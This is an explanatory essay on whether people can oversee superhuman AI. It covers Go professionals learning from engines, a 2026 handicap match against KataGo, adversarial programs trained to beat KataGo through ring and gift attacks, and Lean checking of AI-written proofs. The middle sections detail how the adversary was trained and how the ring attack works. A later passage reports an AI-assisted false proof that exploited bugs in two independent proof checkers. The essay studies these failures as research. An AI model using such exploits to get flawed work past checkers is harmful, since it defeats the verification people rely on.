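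Choi and colleagues analysed 749,190 moves, exactly 30 per game, so they probably looked only at the opening, where each player makes 15 moves. A saving of 0.76 points per move would add up to about 11 points over those 15 moves. A professional who had studied with a program would therefore come out of the opening with a clearly better game against an opponent who hadn't, though the advantage would largely cancel out if both had. Choi and colleagues also find that better moves eventually led to wins.

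Players improved mainly by avoiding bad moves. They made fewer moves that cut their winning probability by 10 percentage points or more, and the worst mistake in a typical game became smaller. They also played the program's first choice more often.

Players at every skill level improved, the weaker ones most. Choi and colleagues point out that this differs from the findings of an earlier chess study, which compared Western European players, who could get chess computers from 1977, with Soviet players, who got them from 1989. The chess computers of that time were weaker than the best players and helped mainly people who lacked good human opponents to practise with. Because the Go programs are stronger than every human player, even the best players can learn from them.

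Younger professionals improved more than older ones. Choi and colleagues attribute this to younger players being more willing and able to use the programs. Young players may also have had fewer habits to give up.

### Openings learned by heart?

Both studies find that players improved in the opening, where recall is most useful. Every ordinary game of Go starts from an empty board, so the same openings recur, while by the middle of the game the players are nearly always in a position nobody has seen before. Shin and colleagues found the largest gap between people and Leela Zero at each player's moves 31 to 60, where people had the most to learn. But from move 51 to move 140, players were no better after Leela Zero than before AlphaGo. The researchers suggest that the middle game may be too complex, and vary too much between games, for people to pick up new strategies.

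Professionals probably learned more from the program than openings to memorise. A player's fiftieth move comes about 100 moves into the game, and nobody can memorise whole-board positions that far ahead. Players may still be able to rely on memory further into the game than one would expect, because some standard corner sequences run for dozens of moves.

Nate Morse, the Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed, thinks programs have made openings depend less on exact sequences. Players used to treat a joseki, an established corner sequence, as something to play out to the end. The programs showed that either player may break it off at almost any point if a move elsewhere is worth more. A professional who copies this has to weigh the corner against the rest of the board, which will be different next time, and that is at least the beginning of reproduction. However, Morse admits to knowing little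 about how the very best players study.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, a larger study that Minkyu Shin published with other colleagues in 2023, covered more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. After superhuman programs arrived, players more often made moves that did not appear in earlier games, and these new moves became associated with better play. So professionals weren't just repeating what other people had played, but they may have memorized the new moves from programs.

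A better test would sort positions by whether the player could have met them in study. Researchers could collect the lines that popular programs recommend, exclude positions from games still following one of them, and see whether players had improved in the rest. Organisers could also start games with a few stones in random places, as Chess960 shuffles the pieces. If players kept most of their improvement, they would have learned something that applies beyond the positions they studied.

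In Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, Lee Sedol compares learning Go from AI to looking at the answer sheet. Morse has a similar complaint about weaker players, who have become too confident that a move is right because KataGo supports it. Morse forms a theory first, such as that an exchange will gain half a point, and then checks it with KataGo. If KataGo shows a loss of three points, the theory needs work. People in the third apartment experiment also committed to an answer first, and there the harm from seeing inside the model disappeared.

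### What agreement with an engine measures

If players choose the engine's top move more often after they have been able to study with it, they have very likely learned from it. But agreement with the engine is much weaker evidence of how well they play. A player who matches the engine on nine moves out of ten but loses 30 percentage points of win probability on the tenth has played worse than one who never matches it but loses only 0.2 points on each move.

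| Player | Agreement with the engine | Average loss per move |
|---|---|---|
| Matches nine times, then blunders | 90% | 3.0 points |
| Always plays a slightly different move | 0% | 0.2 points |

The second player is far better. The gap that both research teams used avoids this problem, as does the accuracy measure in the chess study. Neither measure distinguishes a memorised move from one that the player worked out at the board.

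The study of Korean professionals, like the chess research, used an engine to score players' moves. That engine, Leela Zero, was also one of the programs the players learned from, so a player who had picked up quirks in its play would have seemed to improve. Rescoring the same games with a later, stronger program would show how much this matters. A player who spots an engine's mistake and plays the right move would also get a lower score.

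Go players do seem to catch some errors by programs stronger than themselves. In commentaries on his own world championship games, Shin Jinseo sometimes says that KataGo's recommendation is an error and that another move is correct, according to Morse. Shin also tells students not to stop at the "blue spot", the program's top recommendation. Go Magic's *Learning from Pro autobiographies #4* quotes a passage from his book in which he calls the blue spot merely the proper move and says that a truly brilliant one "must surpass even the AI's calculations". If his objections are usually right, he can spot at least some of KataGo's errors. Someone could check by running KataGo for hours on each disputed position and counting how often it ends up recommending his move.

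### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

Shin played his three-game match against KataGo in July 2026. Under the two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, he placed two black stones before the program moved. The timing rules also favored him. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds for every move and had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking.

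The organisers also left KataGo's handicap mode switched off. Its developers built this mode by having versions that searched many lines play against versions that searched few. The stronger side learned to prefer aggressive moves that a weaker opponent would fail to answer. Without the mode, KataGo plays as if its opponent were as good as itself, so nothing in particular leads it to complicate a lost game.

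Shin lost the first game partly because he misread the program. KataGo began by approaching a corner from an unusual distance. As Morse understood Shin's interview afterwards, Shin took this to mean that KataGo would play to exploit him instead of choosing the best moves. He defended too much, felt he had to make up for it, and started a fight in the centre that he lost. Morse had similarly concluded from the same move that the handicap mode must be on. Both were wrong, though Morse still finds the move astonishingly unlikely with the mode off. They had inferred how the program was playing from one strange move, as Kasparov is said to have done with Deep Blue.

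Shin had a better plan for the second game, which was to play the "flying knife", the long corner sequence he had memorised from KataGo's own answers. It filled a large part of the board with moves he knew to be sound, and left KataGo less room to catch up. Morse's explanation is that KataGo rated the sequence as too difficult for its opponent, since its training doesn't account for a person learning the moves in advance. But the handicap mode was off, so KataGo wasn't adjusting for a weaker opponent, and it probably entered the sequence simply because it rated the moves as highly as any others. Under either explanation, it couldn't take Shin's preparation into account.

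The memorised moves didn't win the game for Shin. KataGo attacked later, and he said he had at one point thought he was losing, but he won by 4.5 points. People who ran KataGo at home with more computing time found different moves for it in that fight, so a less restricted program might well have beaten him.

Shin won the third game by 11.5 points. He avoided fighting, as he had said he would, until move 80, when an attack gave him a large area from the top of the board into the centre. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) gives his lead at the start of that game as 18.5 points, so he gave up only 7. The game lasted 221 moves, according to 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026), so he lost about 0.06 points for each move he made. Morse could find no move that he would call a mistake. Shin gave up some of the points on purpose, in exchange for a simpler position.

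Knowledge of the program helped most here. Shin knew which kinds of position favoured KataGo and could accept some loss to avoid them, even though he couldn't have listed its next ten moves. Imitating it seems to have worked less well for him. Live in the Future quotes Shin as saying after the match that he had "simply copied AI moves" and that this led to heavy fighting and easy losses. The quotation is second-hand but plausible, because a player who copies an engine's style ends up in the open, complicated positions where the engine's judgement matters most.

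### What a handicap win can show

Three games are a small sample, but if Shin's real chance in each had been 10%, roughly what professionals manage with two stones in casual games against FineArt, he would have won at least two only about 3% of the time. His chances on these terms were probably much better than that, but we can't tell from the match whether this was because of his skill, his preparation or the time limits. Lee Sedol's experience suggests that time limits matter. In Kim's *Can't stop AI in Go*, Lee says he lost to a program even with two stones, and later barely won when he had unlimited time and it had 20 seconds a move.

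KataGo's estimate did not usefully predict the result. At the start of the third game it gave Shin a 99% chance of winning, according to 观察者网, although people in the Go world had thought that winning even one game would be a good result for him. The two views are compatible because KataGo's figure assumes that both sides play like KataGo from then on. The gaps in the studies of professionals have the same limitation, since they measure how much a mistake would matter between two engines, and a human opponent may never exploit it.

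Shin could also have won without KataGo making a mistake. A player who starts 18 points ahead wins by losing fewer than 18 points, even against perfect play. Morse hesitates to call any of KataGo's moves in the second game mistakes, since it was behind the whole time and had to try something. So the match offers almost no evidence about error-spotting. It does offer some evidence of reproduction, because in the third game Shin kept finding very good moves in positions he had never studied. But he had much more time than KataGo, and he had steered towards positions in which good moves are easier to find. His 7-point loss of ground doesn't show that he could nearly match KataGo in an even game, because without a lead he would have had to accept the complications he gave up points to avoid. Morse raises the idea but doesn't believe it either.

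His success in the fight in the second game was more surprising, because people rarely survive fights against programs. According to 羊城晚报, when a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, the human opponent is almost certain that it has already calculated a good answer, and this affects the player's nerves and strategy. Kasparov may have made the same assumption when he resigned a game against Deep Blue that he could have drawn.

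Morse attributes KataGo's advantage over Shin to judgement. He rates Shin above KataGo at calculating variations, which Go players call "reading", at one point in the interview and about level with it at another. But Shin may read two lines perfectly, see that he wins by seven, eight or nine points in both, and have no reliable way to tell which is better. Shin noticed the same weakness in 2019, aged 18, when he lost to the Korean program HanDol and told Aju News that there had been "a big difference in judgment".

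If Morse is right, a top professional might be a decent overseer when a program misreads a fight but a poor one when it misjudges a quiet position. Someone who reads as well as the program can prove a misreading by playing out the refutation. There is no refutation to play out when the program misjudges a quiet position by half a point, so the professional can offer only an opinion, which is less accurate than the program's.

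Even an objection based on reading can be mistaken. Morse studied a game that KataGo had played against itself and concluded that one side had overlooked a clever move, some 50 moves ahead, that would decide the game by two points. The person who had run the program checked its records and found that KataGo's analysis had included the move all along. It had played toward that move anyway because the alternatives gave even less chance of avoiding a narrow loss.

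## How were errors in superhuman Go programs found, and could they be repaired?

Morse was wrong about that game, but superhuman Go programs do sometimes make mistakes serious enough that they lose. Lee Sedol provoked one during a match in 2016. Researchers have since found mistakes that can be provoked much more reliably, by training other programs to look for them.

### The game AlphaGo lost

AlphaGo led Lee 3–0 going into their fourth game, on 13 March 2016. At move 78 Lee, playing White, wedged a stone between Black's stones in the centre. The move impressed the human commentators, according to WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016). AlphaGo answered it badly and resigned after 180 moves, beSUCCESS reported.

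Admiring Lee's move was easier than locating AlphaGo's mistake. Hassabis first wrote that AlphaGo "got confused on move 87". 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind’s AlphaGo* reports his correction that the mistake came at move 79 and the program did not detect it until about move 87. Between those moves, anyone who trusted AlphaGo's estimate, as Fan did in the fifth game, would have seen nothing wrong.

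Go players disagreed about whether move 78 was good. Solomon, in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, first suggested that it was a bluff, then took that back and argued that it was at least the best move available and the one most likely to make AlphaGo go wrong. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) ran KataGo on the game, and KataGo still had AlphaGo comfortably ahead after move 78. If KataGo is right, Lee was still losing at that point, and the move worked only because AlphaGo misplayed the reply.

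According to DW, Lee said afterwards that he had discovered two weaknesses in AlphaGo: it had more difficulty playing Black, and it responded badly to unexpected moves. The evidence for the first was thin, since AlphaGo had won the second game as Black. The second was too vague to use again, because a player can't tell from it which unexpected moves will work. Lee had exposed an error but hadn't learned how to produce another, and he lost the fifth game.

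### A program trained to beat one opponent

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023, first posted in 2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues describe a method for beating superhuman Go programs that works nearly every time. Engines like KataGo learn by playing against themselves. The team instead trained a new program, the adversary, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random play, so the team trained it first against weak early versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved.

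The adversary first learned to win by securing one corner and scattering stray stones through KataGo's much larger area. KataGo, which was playing without search, then passed, as players do when they see nothing left to gain. The adversary passed too, which ended the game, and under the computer rules being used, the stray stones stopped KataGo's area from counting. After KataGo's last move, its network predicted on average that it would win by 134.5 points, although it was one move away from losing by 86. The team fixed this by hand, adding a rule that forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,600 test games against the repaired program.

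The team then trained a new adversary against the repaired KataGo, and it found a much more serious weakness. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 lines a move. Wang and colleagues estimate that 128 lines are enough to outplay every human. Even with ten million lines a move, a search that can take a powerful home computer over an hour, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

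The adversary is otherwise a terrible player. It played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats every professional, and nearly any amateur beats the adversary. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle because they put players in a single order.

### How the attack works

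Following the attack requires knowing Go's capture rule. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the opponent captures the whole group by occupying all its liberties, the empty points next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once.

Wang and colleagues describe a typical game, in which KataGo had an estimated 90% chance of winning before move 10.

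1. At move 20, the adversary starts a small block of stones in a part of the board where it looks doomed.
2. KataGo surrounds the block, and the surrounding stones link up into a closed ring.
3. From move 74, the adversary slowly builds a second wall outside the ring, over more than 100 moves. KataGo is far ahead and often plays elsewhere.
4. The ring now has enemy stones both inside and outside and is running short of liberties. KataGo could still save it, and someone who had played Go for a few months might find the move.
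5. At move 189, the adversary closes the last way out. It can now capture the entire ring, and with it the game.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of such a game, and often falls sharply only one move before the capture. In a game on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the estimate was 91% at move 248, under 1% at move 250 and back above 99% at move 254.

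Wu thinks that KataGo's network miscounts the ring's liberties. In the comments under *Go has been un-solved*, Wu compares the network to a game of telephone, in which each point on the board can pass information only to its neighbours. A running count of a group's liberties can pass from stone to stone this way, and the total is correct if the group has ends. A ring has no end, so the count can go round repeatedly and include the same liberties more than once. The network might then count ten or fifteen liberties for a ring that has five, and treat the ring as safe.

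There is good evidence that the ring itself causes the misjudgement. When Wu edited such positions to break the ring but left the inner stones surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without, and found large differences in a few parts of one late layer. Miscounting is a less certain explanation, and Wu was only a little over 70% confident of having the main reason right.

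### A person learns the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied records of the adversary's games and then played without computer help. *Human games* reports that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo and the strongest program available on the server. In the other game, Pelrine captured the ring as planned, but JBXKata005 had enough points left to win. Pelrine also won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 lines a move, and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 lines a move. Pelrine won one game after giving JBXKata005 nine handicap stones, a head start that would let a top human beat practically anyone.

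Other people have used ring attacks against FineArt, ELF OpenGo and several more programs. According to a post in RobertJasiek's thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, even a 5-kyu player, a middling amateur, reported success.

Commenters under *Go has been un-solved* argued about whether Pelrine or the computer deserved the credit. One objected that people were only carrying out a strategy that took a huge computation to find. Another replied that nobody can memorise all the winning lines, so a player has to learn something general and work out how to apply it. The reply is convincing here. In the nine-stone game, KataGo's stones surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the start, so Pelrine had to reproduce the adversary's results by adapting the attack rather than recalling memorised moves.

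Pelrine could not match KataGo at ordinary Go, but could also predict that it would leave the ring undefended, recognise this as a mistake before the capture, and name a better move. This is the clearest evidence from any board game that a weaker player can spot a superhuman program's errors, though only in one kind of position. Wang and colleagues also took five games that KataGo had lost while searching a million lines a move. A human expert identified the last position in each game where KataGo could still have won. When the team let KataGo search a billion lines from each of these positions, it still chose a losing move every time. An overseer who had the expert's knowledge and could veto moves could have saved all five games.

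The study didn't measure false alarms. An overseer who had just learned about the attack might object whenever KataGo formed a ring, although many rings are safe. In the easier cases, counting the liberties would show whether the ring is safe.

### Had anyone noticed before?

Part of the weakness was already known. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu dates the discovery that KataGo misjudges rings to about 2020 or 2021, and recalls testing other engines at the time and finding the same error. In luigi's thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu says that the adversary was the first program built to steer games towards such positions. Wang and colleagues learned of the weakness only after their adversary had found it, and they know of nobody who had exploited it consistently before.

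Professionals had used KataGo for years without making the weakness public, but they had little chance of running into it. Wu estimates that large rings in any danger come up in fewer than one game in a thousand. Among top professionals, a notable case occurs only every few years. Someone who studies with KataGo to find good moves also has no reason to play twenty bad ones to see what happens. The adversary's training, by contrast, rewarded anything that beat KataGo.

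### How players report KataGo's errors

Long before the adversary appeared, Wu was training KataGo on positions it had misjudged. Players post examples in forums and in a computer Go chat group, and Wu uses some of them. Most come from professional games in which a human found a better move than KataGo's analysis did, according to a post in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*. Nobody seems to have counted how often players report a correct move as an error.

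In December 2021 the forum user sunshower posted a ladder, a zigzag chase across the board that beginners learn early. KataGo's highest-rated network of its size chose a losing move in that position even after searching more than 500,000 lines. An older network handled the same position correctly, which suggests that further training can also create errors.

KataGo normally starts its training games from the beginning. To repair an error, Wu has it start a small share of them from the misjudged position and play itself to the end. Someone reporting an error therefore only has to spot it and doesn't need to supply the right move. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* explains that when Wu's team trained KataGo on one famously hard problem, they used positions from human solutions only as starting points and left out people's judgments of them.

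The network first learned to judge rings that were a few moves from capture, and only later the moves leading up to them. In one ring position, the probability its policy assigned to the correct move rose from 2% to 7.8% over three successive networks. People who still run KataGo's smaller, older networks don't benefit from these repairs.

This system can collect only the errors that people notice. Morse told Lantz that the ring attack became famous because it was so easy for humans to understand, and that KataGo's other weaknesses may not be so easy to understand.

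### Attempts at repair

Rings were too rare for players to send in enough examples. In December 2022 Wu spent hours picking positions from the adversary's games and adding variations, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. About 0.08% of KataGo's training games then started from these positions. By May 2023 the latest network, using search, beat the adversary in all 400 test games. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, for about half as long as its original training, and it won 47% of its games with a slightly different ring.

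Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three kinds of repair in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They wanted a program that wouldn't make game-losing blunders a human would avoid, and that no adversary trained with little compute could beat.

One attempted repair was Wu's method, which by then had been running for much longer. Another was an arms race that started from KataGo. In each of nine rounds, the team trained the program against the adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved program. The third was to replace the type of network that Wu blamed for the miscounting with a vision transformer, which can also pass information directly between points that aren't neighbours. The team trained one from scratch until it was strong enough to win two of three games against professionals.

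| Program | Repair | Games won by a newly trained adversary | Lines searched per move by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring positions in training | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More training on ring positions | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | 56% | 65,536 |
| Arms-race program | Nine rounds against adversaries | 42% | 65,536 |
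| Vision transformer | Different network design | 78% | 65,536 |

All the wins in the table came from ring attacks. The rings differed in size, position and contents, but a human would find each about as easy to deal with as the original. A person who understands the attack can handle every ring the same way, by counting each liberty only once. The programs seem to have learned something much narrower from their examples.

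Another adversary found a weakness unrelated to rings. It gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. KataGo then needs to capture one in return but can't, because the rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier board position. This "gift attack" beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 lines a move, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

The vision transformer's losses show that Wu's explanation is incomplete at best, since a network of a different design learned the same error. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training by self-play causes the error. A program that plays only against copies of itself faces opponents with the same weakness, so it rarely loses because of it.

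Repairs also don't carry over to programs trained separately. Positions that Wu added by hand had helped KataGo learn the long corner sequence that Shin Jinseo used in the 2026 match. The vision transformer was trained without those positions and made a mistake in the same sequence against the professional Ryan Li, according to the game notes on *Adversarial policies in Go*.

### How would anyone know that the errors are gone?

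Identifying an error, repairing it and knowing that no similar one remains are very different achievements. Pelrine identified the error after studying some game records. Training the program to resist a particular attack was also fairly easy, and Tseng and colleagues found that it took much less computing than finding the attack. In their arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the program to resist them.

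Showing that no similar errors remain is much harder. The original adversary lost all 400 games against the repaired KataGo, which is strong evidence that the repair worked against that adversary. If its chance of winning each game were p, it would lose all 400 with probability (1 − p)^400, which is below 5% when p exceeds about 0.75%. But this calculation applies only to the adversary as it was when it played those games, and after further training it won nearly half its games against the repaired KataGo.

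A failed search for a new attack is also weak evidence that a program is safe. In the arms race, the programs from rounds five, six and eight looked fairly safe because the adversaries trained against them did poorly, but the final adversary beat all three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training, and that the programs were no safer than the others. Similarly, one adversary won only 4% of games against the final program when it searched 4,096 lines a move. Someone who tested only that adversary might have called the program nearly safe, but another won 42% even when the program searched 16 times as many lines.

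A computer can solve every position in a four-piece chess ending, but Go has about 10^172 possible positions, too many to solve. Tseng and colleagues showed that their repairs increased the compute needed for attacks, but none made attacks impossible. They think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. They also suggest developing ways to find attacks with less compute, and training against a varied population of opponents.

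KataGo has had two more years of training since the last network they tested. Morse says the most obvious ring attacks no longer work against it, and Shin didn't use one in the 2026 match. Morse's claim is an experienced player's judgement rather than a measured win rate, and it covers only attacks that people already know. Morse also believes many other weaknesses remain, but finds them boring because Wu can train KataGo on each one as soon as somebody finds it. That attitude is reasonable for a game, where the only harm from discovering a new weakness is a lost game.

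## Can a mathematical result be checked without being understood?

Go has too many positions for anyone to show that KataGo has no serious errors left. Mathematicians can avoid this problem because a proof can cover infinitely many cases, and a computer can check every step. In 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems, and in at least one case people could be sure the proof was right before anyone understood it.

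### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the program mathematicians use most often to check proofs. It works on formal proofs, which spell out every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026).

Lean can check a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Its library defines an even number as one that equals r + r for some r. The proof starts from m = a + a and n = b + b, uses a + b as the r for m + n, and shows that m + n = (a + b) + (a + b). A part of Lean called the kernel then checks that a + b is a number, that the equation follows from laws of addition it has already checked, and that the result has exactly the form the statement requires. Lean treats a statement as a type, roughly a category of object, and a proof as an object of that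 type, so checking a proof is much like checking that nobody has put text where a program needs a number.

The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it, and regardless of how they found it. The proof can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

Until recently, writing formal proofs was very slow. Hales gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns how densely spheres can be packed. Its formal proof took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

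### What the kernel can't judge

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to judge whether the statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. The obvious way to write this in Lean, with a, b and c as natural numbers, is wrong because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

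That slip would soon be noticed, since a false statement has no proof. A slip that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. If someone wrote "n = 3" instead of "n ≥ 3", the statement would cover only a special case known since the eighteenth century, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

Sometimes the formal statement isn't meant to be the theorem people care about. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who heard only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think the code proved the conjecture.

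Statements can also be too long to check comfortably. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Stating it takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the difficult ones. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If the definitions left out a group that belongs on the list, the statement would be false and unprovable. But a successful proof may not reveal an extra entry, because every simple group would still be on the list.

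### Can the checker be wrong?

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independently written checker. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the disproof exploited two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of one kind of definition, and a week-old version of nanoda accepted the faulty expression that the disproof had put there. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour.

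Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist who works on a rival proof assistant, took the episode as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialised in cybersecurity had found more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. So a second checker does help, but two checkers are not fully independent when an AI is searching for anything they will both accept, much as the adversary that beat KataGo won by finding whatever worked.

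Lean's developers have since added a stronger defence. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new kernel, con-leche, together with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction. Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote both under close human supervision. The official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that set theory is free of contradictions. Gödel showed in 1931 that assumptions of this kind are unavoidable, because no consistent system of sufficient power can prove its own consistency. The proof also doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. To guard against compiler errors, the developers made a second version, con-ron, in another programming language and proved that it follows the same checking procedure.

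Every formal proof rests on axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, one of which allows a proof to pick an element from any nonempty collection. Someone could cheat by adding an axiom that assumes the conclusion, so a careful check includes listing every axiom the theorem depends on.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function takes a complex number s and returns another. Its zeros, the inputs for which it returns 0, determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Some zeros are easy to find, at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the others have real part 1/2. In Mathlib the Riemann hypothesis takes up one line:

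for every complex s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then Re(s) = 1/2.

Starting the natural numbers at 0 is correct here because n = 0 gives the zero at −2. The statement includes the condition s ≠ 1 because the zeta function is undefined at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day by answering the four questions that Buzzard's post recommends asking about AI-generated proofs.

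| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians intended? | It is Mathlib's own definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared its theorem with a separate file containing only the statement |
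| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it |

The first answer is especially strong because people wrote the statement before the proof existed, so nobody could have shaped it to suit Claude's argument. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added the statement to Mathlib.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT was among those who ran the checks. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) show that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms and that the Mathlib files it uses match the official ones byte for byte. Con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds to check the whole proof. Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo both ran their checks with Claude Code, so they relied on an AI from the company that had produced the proof. But both published what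 anyone needs to repeat the checks, so people don't have to take their word for the results.

Hardly anyone could say why the theorem was true. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, estimates that just reading the 17 million lines would take more than 13 years of full-time work. Alpöge didn't publish the written version, which he first described as more than 250,000 pages of "slop". According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he later called that figure a joke, and the real length was about 60,000 pages. Alpöge also admitted that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", Buzzard said (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

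The proof soon became much shorter. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Reading the shorter version at Cutts's speed would take about 16 working days. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version proves exactly the same statements as the original and passed all six kernels.

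Explaining the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein directed three AI systems in writing a 265-page guide, which derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates and an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers. It proves the two estimates but reduces the upper bound to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright, so a reader who wants to know why those hold still has to consult the Lean code. According to McBurnett, Rubinstein then published a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University used Claude to draft a 73-page account that lists the steps it still takes on trust. Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map of the argument with links to the Lean code.

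As of 30 November, people appreciated the proof's outline and probably some of its parts. None of these documents shows that a person can explain the whole argument, and several state where the explanation stops. Even a complete written explanation would not show that anyone understands the proof, because an AI can write one that nobody has followed. A better test would be to insert a false step into the 73-page account and see whether number theorists who have studied it notice.

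There is even less evidence of reproduction. Within ten days of Alpöge's announcement, Axiom extended the method to related functions for whole families of number systems, though the formal proof assumes three published theorems. But Axiom builds AI systems that write proofs, so its success doesn't show that people could extend the method on their own.

### Two results that experts took apart

OpenAI had already settled the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, in its October release. Mathematicians knew that every zero of the zeta function has a real part less than 1, but they couldn't rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis rules them out, because it states that the real part of every zero is below some fixed number less than 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts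 it as one of 377 results OpenAI announced, and quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University as saying that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from it.

Number theorists worked out the ideas behind this proof within two weeks. They had expected any proof to need new concepts, but this one connected existing concepts. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". That remark is good evidence of appreciation, because Dunn had to recognise the ideas and see how they fitted together to make it.

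The same evidence suggests that these experts could not have produced the proof themselves. Radziwiłł and Dunn had pioneered some of the techniques it used but hadn't found the combination that worked. Now that they have seen it, they may be able to find similar ones. To demonstrate reproduction, they would have to use what they have learned to prove something new without AI.

The 3SUM problem is to find out whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could bring the exponent below 2. A similar hypothesis was that no method for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network could bring the exponent below 3. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, bringing the exponents down to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

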